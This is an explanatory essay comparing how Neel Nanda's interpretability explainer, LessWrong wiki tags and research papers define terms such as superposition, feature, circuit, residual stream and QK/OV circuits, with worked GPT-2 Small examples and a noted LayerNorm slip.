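# How glossaries, explainers and community wikis spread the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability

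## What are these glossaries and wikis, and what must a reader know about transformers?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers the network learned in training and the intermediate values it produces on a given input, and try to recover the steps of the computation, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a few long, technical papers. The same words appear in informal documents that a newcomer may well read first: an online glossary, the topic pages of a discussion forum, and the manuals of software libraries.

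Sources do not always define a term, such as "superposition", in the same words. A network represents features, which are properties of its input such as "this text is Python code", using a limited number of dimensions, or separate numbers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that "Superposition simply means that there are more features than dimensions." Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it as "when a model represents more than n features in an n dimensional activation space". The *Superposition* page on the forum LessWrong describes it as "neural nets representing concepts as a superposition of many neurons".

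Nanda's sentence makes the same claim as the paper's, with n standing for the number of dimensions. The forum's sentence gives no count and uses the word it is supposed to explain. LawrenceC (2024) says he wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* after two exchanges in which people took superposition to be nothing more than polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Two exchanges are weak evidence that this mistake is common, and nothing connects them to the wiki page.

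### Who writes these documents, and who checks them

Neel Nanda, who used to work on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the long explainer. He published it on Dynalist, a website for outlines, and keeps a plainer copy on his own site. He complained that the field's jargon was scattered across papers that were well written but not meant as introductions. He offers the document as a reference for looking up terms and as an overview that beginners can read from the top. He asks readers to tell him when they cannot find a term, but he mentions no outside review, and corrections depend on him. He does flag some terms he coined, such as the names for two kinds of superposition.

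A wiki tag is a page that joins a short description to a list of posts on a subject. On LessWrong, any user can create a tag or edit its description. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, the site's team reviews new tags, settles disputes and has the final say on descriptions. The team removes or changes tags that duplicate others, break the site's conventions or "aren't that good". The FAQ describes no step for checking descriptions against the technical literature, and it encourages a looser tone than Wikipedia's.

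The FAQ also gives the purpose of a description, which is to tell people which posts belong under the tag. That is why the superposition entry opens oddly, with "Posts about the concept of superposition". The entry is more a label for a group of 33 posts than a definition, so holding it to a paper's standard is a little unfair. But a newcomer who arrives from a search engine has no way of knowing the description's purpose. A user called duck_master last edited the description on 5 December 2023, and the same text appears on the *Superposition* page of Alignment Forum, a related site for AI alignment research.

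LessWrong has tried to improve how readers judge these pages. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) announced that readers could "like" a whole page. The site had earlier let them vote on individual edits to reward good ones, but the team conceded that this had not quite worked. Users can now also write an alternative version of a page alongside the original. The superposition sentence did not change in the rebuild.

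Library documentation accompanies software such as TransformerLens, a library for examining the internals of language models. Nanda created TransformerLens, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it. Its documentation includes the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which combines text with code that a reader can run. An older copy of the project's introductory file, kept by the software index ecosyste.ms, directs users to the issue tracker for concrete problems and to a chat channel for larger proposals, where they can get a maintainer's opinion. Maintainers who review changes also have to keep the software working. Software tests can catch a function that returns the wrong numbers, but they are unlikely to catch an imprecise sentence about superposition.

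### One sentence through a small transformer

Nearly all the disputed terms name parts of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to be a convenient example. If its input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good continuation is "Paris". Nanda uses this example to illustrate how the parts could divide the work, and does not present it as a measurement of GPT-2 Small.

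A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Rare words break into several tokens, but we will assume that each of these five words is a single token. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, and in GPT-2 Small it contains 768 numbers. The model adds another vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. This gives one vector at each of the five positions, and every later layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its width, 768 here, d_model.

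With no further layers, the model would have to predict the next token straight away. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses such a "zero-layer" transformer. It can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But at the last position of the Eiffel sentence it has only the token "in" to go on, and many words follow "in", so the model needs a way to bring in information from earlier positions.

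Attention heads do that. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. At every position a head multiplies the running vector x by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each:

- a query, q = W_Q x, which encodes what kind of position is relevant to this one;
- a key, k = W_K x, which encodes what kind of position this one is;
- a value, v = W_V x, which encodes the information that the head will copy if it attends here.

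To decide how far position i attends to position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Position j must be i itself or an earlier position, because GPT-2 does not let information flow backwards. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the running vector at position i. (Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which makes no difference to the idea.)

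In the Eiffel sentence, an early head could copy information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", giving that position enough information to identify the landmark. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer would then retrieve the fact that the landmark is in Paris. Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers contains an MLP after its attention heads. The MLP expands the 768 numbers at a position to 3,072, applies a simple non-linear function to each separately, and maps the result back to 768. Each of those 3,072 units is a neuron. An MLP works on one position at a time, so the fact about Paris is still at "Tower" after this step and cannot yet help predict what follows "in".

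A later head can copy the information about Paris from "Tower" to "in". The query at "in" might encode a search for the last token of a proper noun, and the key at "Tower" might mark "Tower" as such a token. If the score is 5 for "Tower" and 0 for each of the other four positions, softmax gives "Tower" a weight of e^5 / (e^5 + 4), or about 0.97, so the head copies mostly the value from "Tower". The information about Paris is in that value, not in the query or the key. This separation between where a head attends and what it copies is the basis of the terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit".

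After the last layer, a matrix converts the running vector at "in" into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. If the heads and MLP layers have worked correctly, "Paris" gets a high logit.

Readers also need to know what a direction in activation space is. Any list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, which is hard to picture but follows the same algebra as a plane. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of the 768 numbers, and a dot product measures how far a vector extends along it. Many researchers think that networks represent features as directions, so that "is in Paris" would be one direction and "is Python code" another. The familiar evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector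 for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

A neuron is also a direction, the one along which only that neuron's value changes. It is special because the MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, so one could rotate that whole space, adjust the matrices on either side to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* generally uses "neuron" only for directions that the architecture singles out, and Nanda insists that there is no such thing as a residual stream neuron.

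### The papers in order of date

- 10 March 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They set out the terms "feature", "circuit" and "polysemantic neuron", and used "superposition" for something they saw there.
- 22 December 2021: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* extended the approach to transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. It is the source for "QK circuit", "OV circuit" and "induction head", and its authors argue for "residual stream" over the older habit of calling those vectors embeddings.
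- 8 March 2022: Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, some of them much larger, and gave the term a more precise definition.
- 14 September 2022: *Toy Models of Superposition* reported experiments in which very small networks, trained on artificial data, stored more features than they had dimensions.
- December 2022: Nanda published the explainer, which devotes a section to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

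The explainer therefore came last. Nanda, who wrote it, also co-wrote the 2021 paper and the one on induction heads, though not *Toy Models of Superposition*. Where the explainer's wording matches that of a paper he co-wrote, it will be hard to tell which of the two a later writer learned from.

The line between reviewed papers and unreviewed glossaries is not sharp. *Zoom In* appeared in the online journal Distill, in an experimental series of invited articles with critical commentary. Anthropic's researchers published the three later papers on their own website. *Zoom In* also ends with a glossary that defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that assigns one number to each input.

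*Zoom In* gives yet another account of "superposition". Olah and colleagues describe a network that has a clean car-detecting neuron in one layer and, in the next, spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They guess that this lets the network fit more features into the neurons it has. The forum's phrase about concepts and "many neurons" is arguably closer to this account than to the 2022 paper's count of features and dimensions, so a comparison with "the original paper" depends on which paper is meant.

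### Mechanism, behaviour and example

Some disagreements between these documents arise only because they use different kinds of definition. A writer can define a thing by its mechanism (how it works inside), its behaviour (what it does on a test), or examples.

The induction head has been defined both by its mechanism and by its behaviour. Olsson and colleagues describe the mechanism as a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it. The later head, the induction head proper, can then find the token that followed a previous copy of the current token, and it copies that token to make it more likely to come next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Their formal definition is based on behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice and test which heads raise the probability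 of the correct repeat. They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head might succeed just by attending to words that would plausibly come next. They say they defined the head by behaviour because tracing the mechanism through the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. A head can therefore qualify even if nobody has worked out how it produces the behaviour.

"Feature" is the term most often defined by example. Nanda calls the idea fuzzy and lists cases, such as a patch of an image that contains a curve and a passage that is a Bible verse. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three working definitions and is written with one of them in mind, but does not commit to it. Examples are easy to learn from but leave borderline cases open. Nanda is unsure, for instance, whether interpretable features include patterns that people cannot see in images but that networks can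 use to classify those images.

Superposition fits the scheme least well. The definition "more features than dimensions" describes the inside of a network, so it is closest to a definition by mechanism, but it states a condition without explaining how a network meets it. Any vagueness in "feature" also carries over to this definition, because nobody can count features without deciding what one is.

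## How does Neel Nanda's 2022 explainer define its terms?

The web version of the explainer runs to about 200,000 characters, roughly the length of a short book, and nearly all of it is nested bullet points. The top bullet of an entry usually gives the definition. The bullets below it give examples, reasons to care about the idea, warnings and digressions, and many have labels such as "Intuition", "Subtlety" or "Tangent". Nanda tells readers to skim the digressions if they get bored.

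The explainer's order suits a reference better than an introduction. It starts with features, circuits and superposition, then covers linear algebra, general machine learning, the transformer, findings about particular circuits, research techniques, software and a catalogue of models. This order doesn't matter to someone looking up a single word, but a beginner who reads from the top meets neurons in the first example of a feature. The entry for "neuron" comes several sections later, after a discussion of superposition that depends on it.

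### Research debt

Nanda says he wants to "resolve some research debt" and to provide "a canonical source for explaining concepts in the field". The phrase "research debt" comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which compares research with software. Programmers take on "technical debt" when they write code quickly in a way that makes later work harder. Researchers take on a similar debt when they publish an idea they haven't properly explained or fully thought through.

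Their argument is about who does the work of understanding, which they call interpretive labor. A writer explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If N researchers all want to follow each other's work, the effort each spends explaining their own ideas stays fixed, while the effort each spends understanding everyone else's grows with N. Eventually that becomes too much, so people move into narrower specialties. Research debt is "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours.

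Olah and Carter call the remedy distillation. A LessWrong wiki page, *Distillation and Pedagogy*, defines that as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. Olah and Carter also think a good explanation often transforms the idea, for instance by finding a better abstraction or notation, and that this can take as much effort as the original discovery. By that standard, a glossary writer has some freedom to change the terms, as Nanda does.

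They also doubt that one person can clear a field's debt by writing a textbook, because that person's energy is "spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch". The explainer is close to such a textbook, and it is uneven in the way they would predict. The entries on attention heads are detailed and confident, but Nanda writes "Don't trust me on these" about techniques for reducing the number of dimensions in a dataset.

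### "Feature": a definition with its conditions further down

The entry for "feature" begins with "a property of an input to the model, or some subset of that input". The subset might be one token or one patch of an image. Nanda admits that the idea is fuzzy, then gives nine examples, including "this token is in a news headline in a Reuters article".

Other bullets make the definition much narrower by describing how people use the word in practice. A feature is normally a property that the network actually represents. It also has to generalise, so "is this a dog" qualifies and "is this the specific picture that appeared in the training data" does not. Under the first bullet alone, "this sentence has an odd number of letters" would be a feature even if no network represented it. Nanda uses the narrower meaning in the rest of the document.

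*Zoom In*'s glossary defines a feature differently, as a "scalar function of the input". For Olah and colleagues, a network's features are directions, and often simply individual neurons. A separate entry covers the "meaningful feature", which responds to a property that people can put into words, such as the presence of a curve. The glossary also includes the "polysemantic feature", such as a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In Nanda's terms, that neuron corresponds to several features rather than being one itself, so "polysemantic feature" would make little sense.

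The difference matters when counting features, which the definition of superposition requires. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the "vehicle", a component inside the model such as a neuron or a direction, from the "content", a property of the input such as a curve or positive sentiment. Nanda defines a feature as the content, while *Zoom In* mostly defines it as the vehicle.

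Nanda's definition has an advantage over the paper's. Because he defines a feature as a property, he can treat "features as directions" as a separate hypothesis about how networks represent such properties, and "features as neurons" as a narrower hypothesis. If he had defined features as neurons, he could hardly ask whether the narrower hypothesis is true. He thinks it is mostly true of InceptionV1 and at best slightly true of transformers.

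He is less careful a few lines later, where he writes that "Features are the fundamental building block of models". Olah and colleagues made nearly the same statement, but as the first of three claims they called "deliberately speculative", and they reported that researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features exist. In his entry on "feature", Nanda warns that the word is vague but does not mention this disagreement.

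### "Circuit": two accounts of what counts

Nanda first defines a "circuit" as the subset of a model's weights and non-linearities that maps a set of earlier features to a set of later ones. He then calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" and offers a looser intuition, that a circuit is a part of the model that does some understandable computation to produce interpretable features from earlier interpretable ones. Ideally the steps in between would be interpretable too, "but this is not essential".

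That last concession turns out to be important for one of his three examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how GPT-2 Small handles sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The model correctly predicts "Mary", and the researchers traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads:

- Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
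- Others carry that information to the end of the sentence.
- The information stops a last group of heads from attending to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

Nanda thinks highly of this work but points out that the experiments do not identify one of the features involved. They reliably show only that some feature passes from the second group of heads to the last and suppresses their attention. Under a stricter definition of a circuit, which required every step to be interpretable, the researchers would have found only part of one.

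He credits Redwood with a different account, under which the gap does not count against the circuit. It treats the whole model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and neurons. An edge is the part of a later component's input that comes from an earlier component's output. A circuit is a set of nodes and edges that is sufficient for the computation. This works in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can replace one component's output and leave the others alone.

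Nanda sees the appeal of the graph account, which can treat a whole attention head as a node. It is hard to say what feature a head represents, because a head in GPT-2 Small writes to 64 dimensions and nothing in the architecture favours particular directions among them. Redwood also based a test called causal scrubbing on this account. Researchers state which parts of the model do not matter for a behaviour, replace the outputs of those parts with their outputs on randomly chosen inputs, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

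This could easily lead a reader to conclude, mistakenly, that Redwood came up with the idea of a circuit as a subgraph. *Zoom In* had already defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network" in 2020. In Olah and colleagues' graph, the nodes are features (neurons or directions), and the edges join only adjacent layers. If W is the matrix of weights between two layers, and n_1 and n_2 are directions in those layers, the edge between the directions has the weight n_1 W n_2^T.

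Redwood's version lets a node be an entire head and an edge skip layers, as it must in a transformer. It adds the requirement that the subgraph be sufficient for the behaviour. Nanda is right to credit Redwood with a distinct view, but he presents two halves of the 2020 definition as competing views. *Zoom In* defined a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes were features.

### What Nanda does with inherited terms

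Most of Nanda's terms come from earlier work, and he usually restates their definitions. He defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms", and adds the familiar comparison with a compiled program. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the same series as *Zoom In*, had already made this comparison more cautiously. It describes the problem as only "a little bit like" reverse engineering a program, and also compares it with neuroscience. Nanda's shorter version is easier to remember, but it suggests that there is a tidy original to recover, even though GPT-2's weights were not compiled from source code written by a programmer.

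Nanda sometimes gives an existing term a different meaning. He uses "QK circuit" for a different matrix from the one in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and warns that this "could easily get confusing". He also coins terms and labels them as his own. He describes the names for his two kinds of superposition as "terms invented by me". He also names the four steps of LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, and marks those names as "my terminology, this is not standard". These notes are useful because they warn readers not to expect his terms in the papers. He is vaguer about the origin of "bigram/trigram munging", his entry for predictions that rest on many weak statistical correlations, which he calls "an informal term" without indicating who uses it.

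Unusually, Nanda advises readers to avoid the term "virtual weights", which comes from *A Mathematical Framework*, a paper he co-wrote. Suppose an earlier component writes to the residual stream through a matrix O, and a later component reads from it through a matrix I. The product OI describes how the later component responds to the earlier one, as if a set of weights connected them directly. Those weights are "virtual" because they are not among the parameters the model learned.

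The explainer has no separate entry for the term. It comes up under "composition score", a measure of how far two heads work together:

score = |OI| / (|O| |I|)

Here |M| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. In the simplest case, the earlier head writes along a single direction and the later head reads along a single direction. The score is then 1 if the two directions line up, and 0 if they are at right angles, so that the later head picks up nothing from the earlier one. Nanda notes that the paper first described this as virtual weights. He finds the concept as explained there "fuzzy and confusing" and recommends not focusing on it.

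Nanda seems to object more to the explanation of "virtual weights" than to the mathematics, since the score uses the same product OI. He also has doubts about the score, which in his experience works well for induction heads in toy models but poorly for the John and Mary circuit. Fuzziness is an odd reason to drop "virtual weights" when he keeps "feature" and "circuit", which he also calls fuzzy, and a product of two matrices is more exact than either. His advice also looks dated, since Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work uses the term prominently, for connections between features that stay the same whatever the prompt.

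### A document from December 2022

The explainer has no entries for sparse autoencoders, transcoders or attribution graphs, three terms that newcomers now meet early. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active units at a time. An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. The explainer's closest entry is a short one on sparse coding, the branch of mathematics behind sparse autoencoders.

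The missing material has become central to the field. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, covers the field in a chapter called "Mechanistic Interpretability, Superposition, and Sparse Autoencoders".

The new tools have also given "feature" another meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit of a sparse autoencoder. The title makes sense only in that usage, because a learned unit labelled "coffee" can fire on any text. For Nanda, a feature is a property of the input, so a text about coffins could not have the feature "is about coffee". A reader of the paper who looked up the word in his explainer would get the wrong definition.

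The web version has no revision note, and in it Nanda still describes Neuroscope, his website for browsing neurons, as "very much in development". One sentence in the discussion of features breaks off at "it matters whether the feature".

Nanda's views have changed more than the explainer has. In 2022 he took induction heads as evidence that the attention head is the right unit for analysing an attention layer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not naturally break down into heads, neurons or layers, and that individual heads are polysemantic, much as neurons are. Nanda is a co-author, although the review carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect each author's opinion.

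His aims have changed more clearly. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely, which is how the explainer defines the field. In the same interview Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a given concept. The explainer lists probing under "Non-MI Techniques".

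In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (September 2025), Nanda advises beginners to spend at most a month covering the basics broadly, and then to learn by doing research projects that last one to five days. This schedule leaves little time for reading a book-length glossary from start to finish.

One learner's notes on the guide, *Neel Nanda's tutorial*, list what the writer took from it, including coding a small GPT-2, activation patching, probes and sparse autoencoders, with a 2024 review by Ferrando and colleagues for reference. The notes also list *A Mathematical Framework*, with the comment "Kind of too complicated for me right now". One person's notes are poor evidence about newcomers in general, but they suggest that some of the research debt Nanda wrote about in 2022 remains.

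### Is it right to leave the definitions fuzzy?

A strict definition can settle a question that researchers should be investigating. In 2020, Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to a "pre-paradigmatic" field, whose members do not yet agree on what they are studying or how to judge results. If Nanda had defined a feature as a direction, his readers would have learned a hypothesis as if it were a definition.

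Later writers have not settled how to define a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This is stricter than Nanda's definition because it requires a causal role, but the paper explicitly leaves the structure's mathematical form open. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called "features", including neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits, and attributes the confusion to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. If that is correct, Nanda could not have removed the vagueness in 2022 by writing more carefully.

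People who use the explainer as a reference can miss its caveats, because they read the top bullet and the conditions and admissions of doubt are mostly further down. Its stated aim of being "canonical" also makes them more likely to trust what they read. Caveats are also easily lost between one document and the next. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says without qualification that "The fundamental unit of neural network representations is a feature", which is close to the claim that *Zoom In* called speculative. Nanda wrote something similar with as little hedging, but nothing shows that the sentence came from him.

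On balance, the openness seems right for "feature" and "circuit", where a precise definition would have been premature. Ambiguity is a different problem and much easier to fix, because a writer can say whether "feature" refers to a property of the text or to something inside the network without having a theory of features. Nanda's first line says which he means, but he could have added a bullet noting that *Zoom In* uses the word for the other.

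## What do "residual stream", "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" name?

"Residual stream", "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" name things that a researcher can compute from a model, so a reader can compare two definitions by doing the algebra. "Feature" and "circuit" are hard to check because neither has an agreed formula. Nanda defines the residual stream as he and his co-authors did in 2021, but he uses "QK circuit" for a different matrix. One of his formulas also does not fit the shapes he states for its parts.

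### The residual stream is a running sum

Let x_0 be the token's embedding plus the position vector, and let a_n and m_n be what the attention heads and the MLP in layer n add. After layer n the residual stream at that position is

x_n = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_n + m_n)

By the end, GPT-2 Small's 12 layers have made 24 additions to x_0.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as this sum, and Nanda's wording is almost the same. They prefer "residual stream" to "embedding" because the name reminds readers that layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, and avoids suggesting that the vector describes only the current token. In the Eiffel Tower example, the vector at "in" ends up carrying information about Paris, so "the embedding of 'in'" would be a poor description. Nanda adds that each position has its own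 stream, so the five-token Eiffel sentence has five.

Nanda calls the stream the transformer's "shared bandwidth/shared memory", because layers have no other way to pass information between them. The terms "bandwidth" and "memory" come from the paper by Elhage and colleagues, which uses them for the stream's dimensions and explains why those dimensions are scarce. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, the 11 MLPs before the last layer contain 33,792 neurons, all of which write to the same 768 dimensions.

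Information stays in the residual stream until a layer removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons do this. The input and output weights of these neurons point in nearly opposite directions, so each neuron writes roughly the negative of what it reads. The researchers caution that such neurons might delete information only under certain conditions. Still, this is at least some evidence that models clear space in the stream, which supports the explainer's use of the word "memory".

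### The phrase before 2021

Elhage and colleagues introduce the term as "what we call the 'residual stream'", which sounds like a coinage. They trace the design to earlier networks but do not mention earlier uses of the phrase. Targ, Almeida and Lyman (2016), in *Resnet in Resnet*, had used it five years before, for a network that classifies images. Their network has a residual stream r and a "transient stream" t that run side by side and exchange information. In its simplest form, the update for r is

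r_next = σ(conv(r) + conv(t) + r)

Here each "conv" is a separate learned operation on the image, and σ normalises the total and sets negative values to zero. Because σ acts on the whole total at every layer, r is not a running sum in the transformer's sense. Targ and colleagues added the second stream because they worried that a residual network accumulates features that later layers no longer need, and they thought a layer would struggle to learn the subtraction that removes them. If Elhage and colleagues interpreted the neurons they studied correctly, transformers do learn this subtraction.

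Later in 2016, *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes* presented a network that labels the parts of a street photograph. Its residual stream keeps the image at full resolution so that the boundaries between objects stay sharp, while a "pooling stream" shrinks the image and enlarges it again. *Wide-Area Land Cover Mapping with Sentinel-1 Imagery using Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2019) describes the same network in the same terms. In these image networks the residual stream is one of two parallel streams, whereas a transformer has only one.

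There is no evidence that Elhage and colleagues took the phrase from this work. "Residual" was already the standard word for such networks and "stream" is an obvious metaphor, so they may well have arrived at it independently. They gave the phrase its transformer meaning and added the idea that layers communicate through the stream.

Researchers have since taken the phrase "residual stream" back to image networks. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied how each block of an image classifier changes the stream. Some channels pass their input feature through, others take on the block's new feature, and others mix the two. The sum formula does not hold exactly for ResNets, which apply a non-linear function to the stream itself, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Longon also notes that InceptionV1, the network studied in *Zoom In*, has no residual stream, so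 the term was not needed in that paper.

### Skip connections and hidden states

A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output:

output = layer(x) + x

Chaining 24 of these gives the sum above, so "skip connection" and "residual stream" describe the same arithmetic. The skip connection is the path around one layer, and the stream is the total that all those paths carry forward. Nanda gives the skip-connection account but finds it less helpful, because the skip connection carries far more information than any single layer's output and because the layer that uses a piece of information is often not the next one.

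The two names also reflect different interests. Targ and colleagues valued skip connections because they make very deep networks easier to train. Zhang (2026), in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures*, agrees with recent work that the pathway is part of how the model represents information, not just "optimization plumbing". Zhang contrasts the residual stream, which usually combines information across layers by fixed addition, with attention, which mixes information across positions by amounts that depend on the input.

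In a residual network, the residual is what a layer adds. The residual stream is the sum of these residuals and a starting vector, so "residual" is a slightly awkward name for it. In *Patterns and Messages*, a series of tutorials on attention, McCormick (2025) thinks the word can mislead and recommends drawing the stream to one side, with each component reading from it and writing back.

"Hidden state" is a more general name for a network's internal vector and implies nothing about how the network built it. For GPT-2 Small, the hidden state after layer 5 and the residual stream after layer 5 are the same 768 numbers. Nanda lists "hidden_size" as another name for d_model. The documentation of Tuned Lens, a tool that reads a prediction out of each layer, treats "intermediate representations" and "the residual stream" as the same thing.

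The equivalence does not hold for every network. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, has both a memory state and a hidden state. Targ and colleagues also discuss a related network with "hidden" and "context" units, and liken the context units rather than the hidden units to their residual stream.

### A slip about LayerNorm

LayerNorm rescales a copy of the residual stream for each layer to read. Nanda writes that LayerNorm roughly gives the vector "mean 0 and norm 1" before applying learned adjustments, but 1 is the wrong value for the norm. The norm is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

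The vector (1, 1, 7, 7) illustrates this. Subtracting its mean, 4, leaves (−3, −3, 3, 3), and dividing by the standard deviation, 3, leaves (−1, −1, 1, 1). The variance is now 1, but the norm is √4 = 2. In general, a vector with mean 0 and variance 1 has norm √d, where d is the number of entries. For GPT-2 Small that is √768, or about 27.7.

Nanda repeats the slip in his entries on RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm, and SoLU, an activation function that he describes together with a LayerNorm. But in his four-step description of LayerNorm, he correctly says to divide by the standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues are imprecise in a different way, describing the step in their appendix as normalising "by variance". Read literally, this would mean dividing by 9 in the example instead of 3.

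The slip is harmless for someone who only wants to know what LayerNorm is for, because it changes the vector's length but not its direction. It would matter to someone who wrote code from the first sentence and loaded GPT-2's trained weights. If we ignore the small constants called biases, every query and key would be 27.7 times too short, so every attention score would be 768 times too small. In the Eiffel Tower example, a score of 5 for "Tower" would shrink to about 0.007, and the token's attention weight would fall from 0.97 to 0.20, so the head would spread its attention almost evenly over the five tokens.

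### From queries and keys to two matrices

In GPT-2 Small, a head's matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and its output matrix W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns. The usual code joins the results of all 12 heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix, which obscures each head's W_O. Elhage and colleagues split the large matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and show that adding the 12 separate outputs gives the same answer. In exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that carries their paper, learners describe a single head using just the four matrices.

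The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of a query and a key. Writing ^T for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and substituting the definitions gives

score_ij = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

The query and the key have disappeared, and one matrix remains between the two residual stream vectors:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

If A_ij is the attention weight that softmax produces from this score, the head's output at position i is

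output_i = W_O (sum over j of A_ij W_V x_j) = sum over j of A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

W_O can move inside the sum because multiplying a total by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. This leaves a second matrix:

W_OV = W_O W_V

Both products are 768 by 768 matrices. Their rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can produce, is at most 64, because everything must pass through a query, key or value of 64 numbers.

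Researchers use the products because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. If someone doubled every entry of W_Q and halved every entry of W_K, the queries and keys would change but the attention scores would not. Nanda concludes that queries, keys and values are unlikely to mean much on their own. Nobody would run a model with the combined matrix, though, since W_QK contains 589,824 numbers, while W_Q and W_K together contain 98,304.

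McCormick worked out much the same rearrangement before learning that interpretability researchers already used it. He proposes the name "message" for the output of W_OV for a token, which another position receives if it attends to that token.

### Why "one … four" can lead to "three"

The formula for output_i also shows what the destination token, the one at position i, can influence. Its vector x_i affects the weights A_ij, which determine where the head looks. What the head copies from position j is W_OV x_j, and x_i does not appear in that expression. (If the head attends to its own position, x_i is also the source, but then it plays the role of x_j.)

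Elhage and colleagues support the separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, save its attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. If the model has only attention layers and LayerNorm is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only non-linearity was in computing the attention weights.

This separation produces a predictable kind of error. A skip trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B → C", in which an earlier token A makes C more likely to follow B. Nanda's example has two sensible patterns for text that counts upwards, "one … two → three" and "one … four → five". If a single head handles both, "two" and "four" both have to attend to "one", and the information copied from "one" has to raise both "three" and "five" in either case.

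If full attention to "one" would add 4 to the logits of both "three" and "five", then attention from "two" with weight 0.8 adds 3.2 to each, and attention from "four" with weight 0.5 adds 2 to each. The destination token scales both increases equally, so it cannot make the head raise one logit more than the other. The head therefore also promotes "one … four → three" and, although Nanda does not list it, "one … two → five".

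Elhage and colleagues explain that the ideal would be a function f(a, b, c) of the source, destination and next token, but a single head can only compute a product, f_1(a, b) f_2(a, c). In their example, a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They report that they often found such errors in the weights of one-layer models, though they chose the published examples partly for being interesting.

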